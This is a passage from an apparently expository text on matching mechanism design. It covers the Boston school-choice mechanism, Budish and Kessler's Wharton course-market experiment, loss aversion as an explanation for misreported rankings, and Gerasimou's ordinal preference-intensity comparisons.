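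#### Limiting how often people can claim to care

A group that makes many separate decisions can get close to efficiency by linking them, as Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007. Each person's reports, taken together, must match the known distribution of preferences. If committee members typically feel strongly about one issue in five, each may claim to feel strongly in 20 of 100 independent votes. Someone who wastes a claim on an issue she hardly cares about can't use it later. The limited supply of claims works like the artificial money in the pseudo-market.

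### The Boston school-choice mechanism

Boston, like Cambridge, used to assign school places by immediate acceptance, so its families also had a reason to list a safer school first. Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Yeon-Koo Che and Yosuke Yasuda defended this method in a 2011 article that economists often cite in favour of using intensities.

Suppose three schools have one place each and no priorities. Ann, Bob and Carol all rank the schools A, B, C. They all value A at 1 and C at 0, but Ann values B at 0.9, while Bob and Carol value it at 0.1. Deferred acceptance with a random tie-break gives everyone a one-third chance of each school. Under immediate acceptance, Ann does best to list B first and get it for certain, while Bob and Carol compete for A and the loser goes to C.

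| | Deferred acceptance | Immediate acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Bob | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Carol | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Ann's list misstates her ranking, but it shows that she doesn't think A is worth the risk. Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda proved that when all students rank the schools alike and schools have no priorities, no student is worse off on average in a symmetric equilibrium of the Boston mechanism than under deferred acceptance. Any student could choose her list at random, with the same probabilities as a typical student, and get an equal share of the chances at every school, as she would under deferred acceptance. Her equilibrium choice must be at least as good for her.

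The argument requires families to understand the rules and predict how others will behave. If Ann simply lists A first, she loses much of her advantage. The argument also doesn't cover cities where families disagree about which schools are best or where schools favour siblings and neighbours.

### How accurately can people report?

All these mechanisms assume that people know their own utilities. Budish and Kessler (2016), in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, tested this assumption with 132 business students at the Wharton School, which was considering assigning courses with a mechanism based on the pseudo-market. In this mechanism, students have almost equal budgets of artificial money, a computer finds approximate market prices, and each student gets the best schedule she can afford.

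The mechanism requires only a student's ranking of schedules, but there can be hundreds of millions of schedules, too many for anyone to list in order. Students instead gave each course a value from 1 to 100 and could add or subtract points for particular pairs of courses. The computer added these numbers up to rank the schedules, so reporting intensities for single courses was a shorter way for students to report their rankings of whole schedules.

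In each of eight sessions, students used both the course market and the school's existing auction, in which they bid points for courses. There were 25 courses with three to five places each, and students had ten minutes to report their values for the course market. They then chose the schedule they preferred from each of up to 19 pairs. Budish and Kessler treated these choices as the students' true preferences and checked whether the reported values predicted them.

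The values predicted 84% of the choices, and 92% of those in which students strongly preferred one schedule. Large errors were rare, but three quarters of the students contradicted their own values at least once.

Contradictions were 21 percentage points more likely when the prediction depended on intensities. If one schedule contains a student's first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth choices and another contains her second, fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth, the order of the courses is enough to rank the first schedule higher. Comparing her first, second, eighth, ninth and tenth choices with her third to seventh requires knowing how much better the top two are. Some of the 21-point difference arises because the schedules in such comparisons are often closer in value. When Budish and Kessler controlled for this closeness, using the reported values, a difference of 15 points remained.

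The errors cost the course market much of its advantage over the auction:

| Number of students for whom | Course market | Auction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct choices favoured the schedule from | 56 | 42 |
| Reported values favoured the schedule from | 79 | 35 |
| Direct choices showed less envy under | 40 | 23 |
| Reported values showed less envy under | 35 | 4 |

The remaining students had no consistent preference, received the same schedule twice, or experienced equal envy or none. The result for direct choices of schedules is fairly weak evidence, since chance alone would favour the course market by at least this much about 9% of the time.

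The students had nothing at stake, so they may have made less effort than they would in real life. They had also used the auction before but not the course market. Both probably biased the results against the course market. But the students were told to report truthfully, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have tried to manipulate the mechanism. Wharton adopted the course market in 2013. The share of students who called the system effective or very effective rose from 24% in the auction's last year to 53% in the course market's first.

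### Rankings can be wrong too

Wharton's students had more trouble with intensities than with rankings. But people sometimes submit false rankings even when they can't gain by doing so. In *The limits of incentives in economic matching procedures* (2021), Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer report clear evidence of this among applicants to graduate programmes in psychology in Israel.

These programmes introduced a version of deferred acceptance in 2014. According to *Strategic behavior in a strategy proof environment*, an earlier draft of the study, applicants rank combinations of a programme and its terms, so they can list the same programme with and without funding as two separate options. The mechanism was meant to be strategy-proof, so listing the funded place first shouldn't reduce an applicant's chance of the unfunded one. Many applicants still reported that they would rather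 not have the funding.

Researchers usually can't tell whether a ranking is false, because they don't know what the person wants. Here they can be fairly sure that applicants prefer funding, since it is worth money and is also a sign of ability. They couldn't detect the same misreports if the options were different schools. Weaker applicants were more likely to misreport, and surveys suggest that other kinds of misreporting are also common.

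Some applicants may have misunderstood the rules or doubted that honesty was safe. Bnaya Dreyfuss, Ori Heffetz and Matthew Rabin suggest another explanation, *loss aversion*. People compare what they get with what they expected, and a disappointment hurts them more than an equally large pleasant surprise pleases them.

Suppose an applicant is sure of a place and has a 10% chance of funding, which is worth 1 to her. If she asks for funding, it adds 0.1 to her utility on average. But her hopes also matter:

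- With a probability of 0.1 she gets the funding and is pleasantly surprised by 0.9, because she expected only 0.1. This adds 0.09 on average.
- With a probability of 0.9 she doesn't get it and is disappointed by 0.1. If disappointments count 2.5 times as much as pleasant surprises, this subtracts 0.225 on average.

The total is 0.1 + 0.09 − 0.225, or −0.035, so she prefers not to ask. If the chance of funding were 50%, the total would be +0.125, and she would ask. This fits the finding about weaker applicants, who are less likely to get funding. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin also reanalysed data from laboratory experiments with random priority and found that a model with loss aversion fits people's choices better than one without it.

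An applicant like this turns down a lottery that stochastically dominates the one she chooses, though she isn't making a mistake. The definition of strategy-proofness for rankings assumes that nobody does this, and so do Carroll's results, even though they cover many attitudes to risk. So collecting only rankings doesn't guarantee honest reports. A model that treats school lists like those in Paris as honest will also underestimate how much students like the popular schools they leave out.

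### Between rankings and numbers

A designer can let people choose how much detail to report, as in Fisher's model. Even if everyone is honest, pseudo-markets don't always maximise total utility. In the example with Ann, Bob and Carol, the pseudo-market's total was about 1.87, but giving b to Ann for certain and tossing a coin to decide whether Bob or Carol gets a would give 1.9. Fisher proposes a "Simple Mechanism" that maximises total utility if people are honest and treats people with the same preferences equally. The mechanism is almost, but not exactly, Bayesian incentive compatible.

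In *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons* (2019), Georgios Gerasimou instead asks people to compare intensities without using numbers. A parent might be able to say "I prefer school A to school B more than I prefer C to D" without knowing how many times more. Such answers only have to be consistent and treat an improvement as at least as large as any step it contains. The improvement doesn't have to equal the sum of those steps, as it would with utility numbers.

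These questions also separate strength of preference from attitudes to risk, whereas someone who turns down a lottery may simply dislike gambling. But no ordinary choice directly shows whether a parent's answer about schools is true. Gerasimou suggests that response times, survey ratings or willingness to pay could give indirect evidence, for instance if people choose faster when they strongly prefer one option.

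Gerasimou (2020), in *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities*, shows that a person who has already ranked n goods can rank all the improvements from one good to another by size by answering n(n − 1)/2 − 2 questions. That is four questions for four goods and 43 for ten. For some of these, she has to pick the largest of several improvements.

Gerasimou compares people by where an improvement ranks among each person's own improvements. Suppose two football fans prefer ticket a to ticket b and ticket b to ticket c. The first values them at $2,000, $1,500 and $800, and the second at $100, $40 and $20. A designer who adds up dollars gives a to the first fan, who would pay $500 more for it than for b. Gerasimou's criterion gives a to the second fan, because the step from b to a is larger than the step from c to b for him but smaller for the first fan. This prevents rich people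 from getting more only because their dollar values are larger. But the criterion is a convention, like giving everyone's best outcome a utility of 1 and worst outcome a utility of 0, and it would be wrong if the first fan really did care more.

Gerasimou uses this comparison to choose between efficient assignments. If two people could swap goods and both want the same one, it should go to the person who ranks that improvement higher. With three people, at least one assignment always passes every such comparison. With four or more, the comparisons can form a cycle, but this happened in only 2 of a million random cases with four people and 184 of a million with five. In the five-person cases, the criterion reduced the average number of acceptable assignments from about 12 to 2.4.

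To apply the criterion, Gerasimou adds a second stage to random priority, in which people swap goods based on their reported intensities. This gives them a reason to lie. Suppose Ann and Bob both rank a above b above c, and Carol wants c. Ann's preference for a over b is stronger than her preference for b over c, and Bob's is the reverse. If both are honest, Ann always ends up with a. If Bob claims to have the same intensities as Ann, their reports tie, nobody swaps, and he keeps a whenever he comes before her in the random order, which happens half the time. (Gerasimou says the lie wins a back from Ann after the first stage, but a tie doesn't trigger a swap.) Gerasimou points out that people lie in the opposite direction under the Boston mechanism, where families hide their interest in a popular school.
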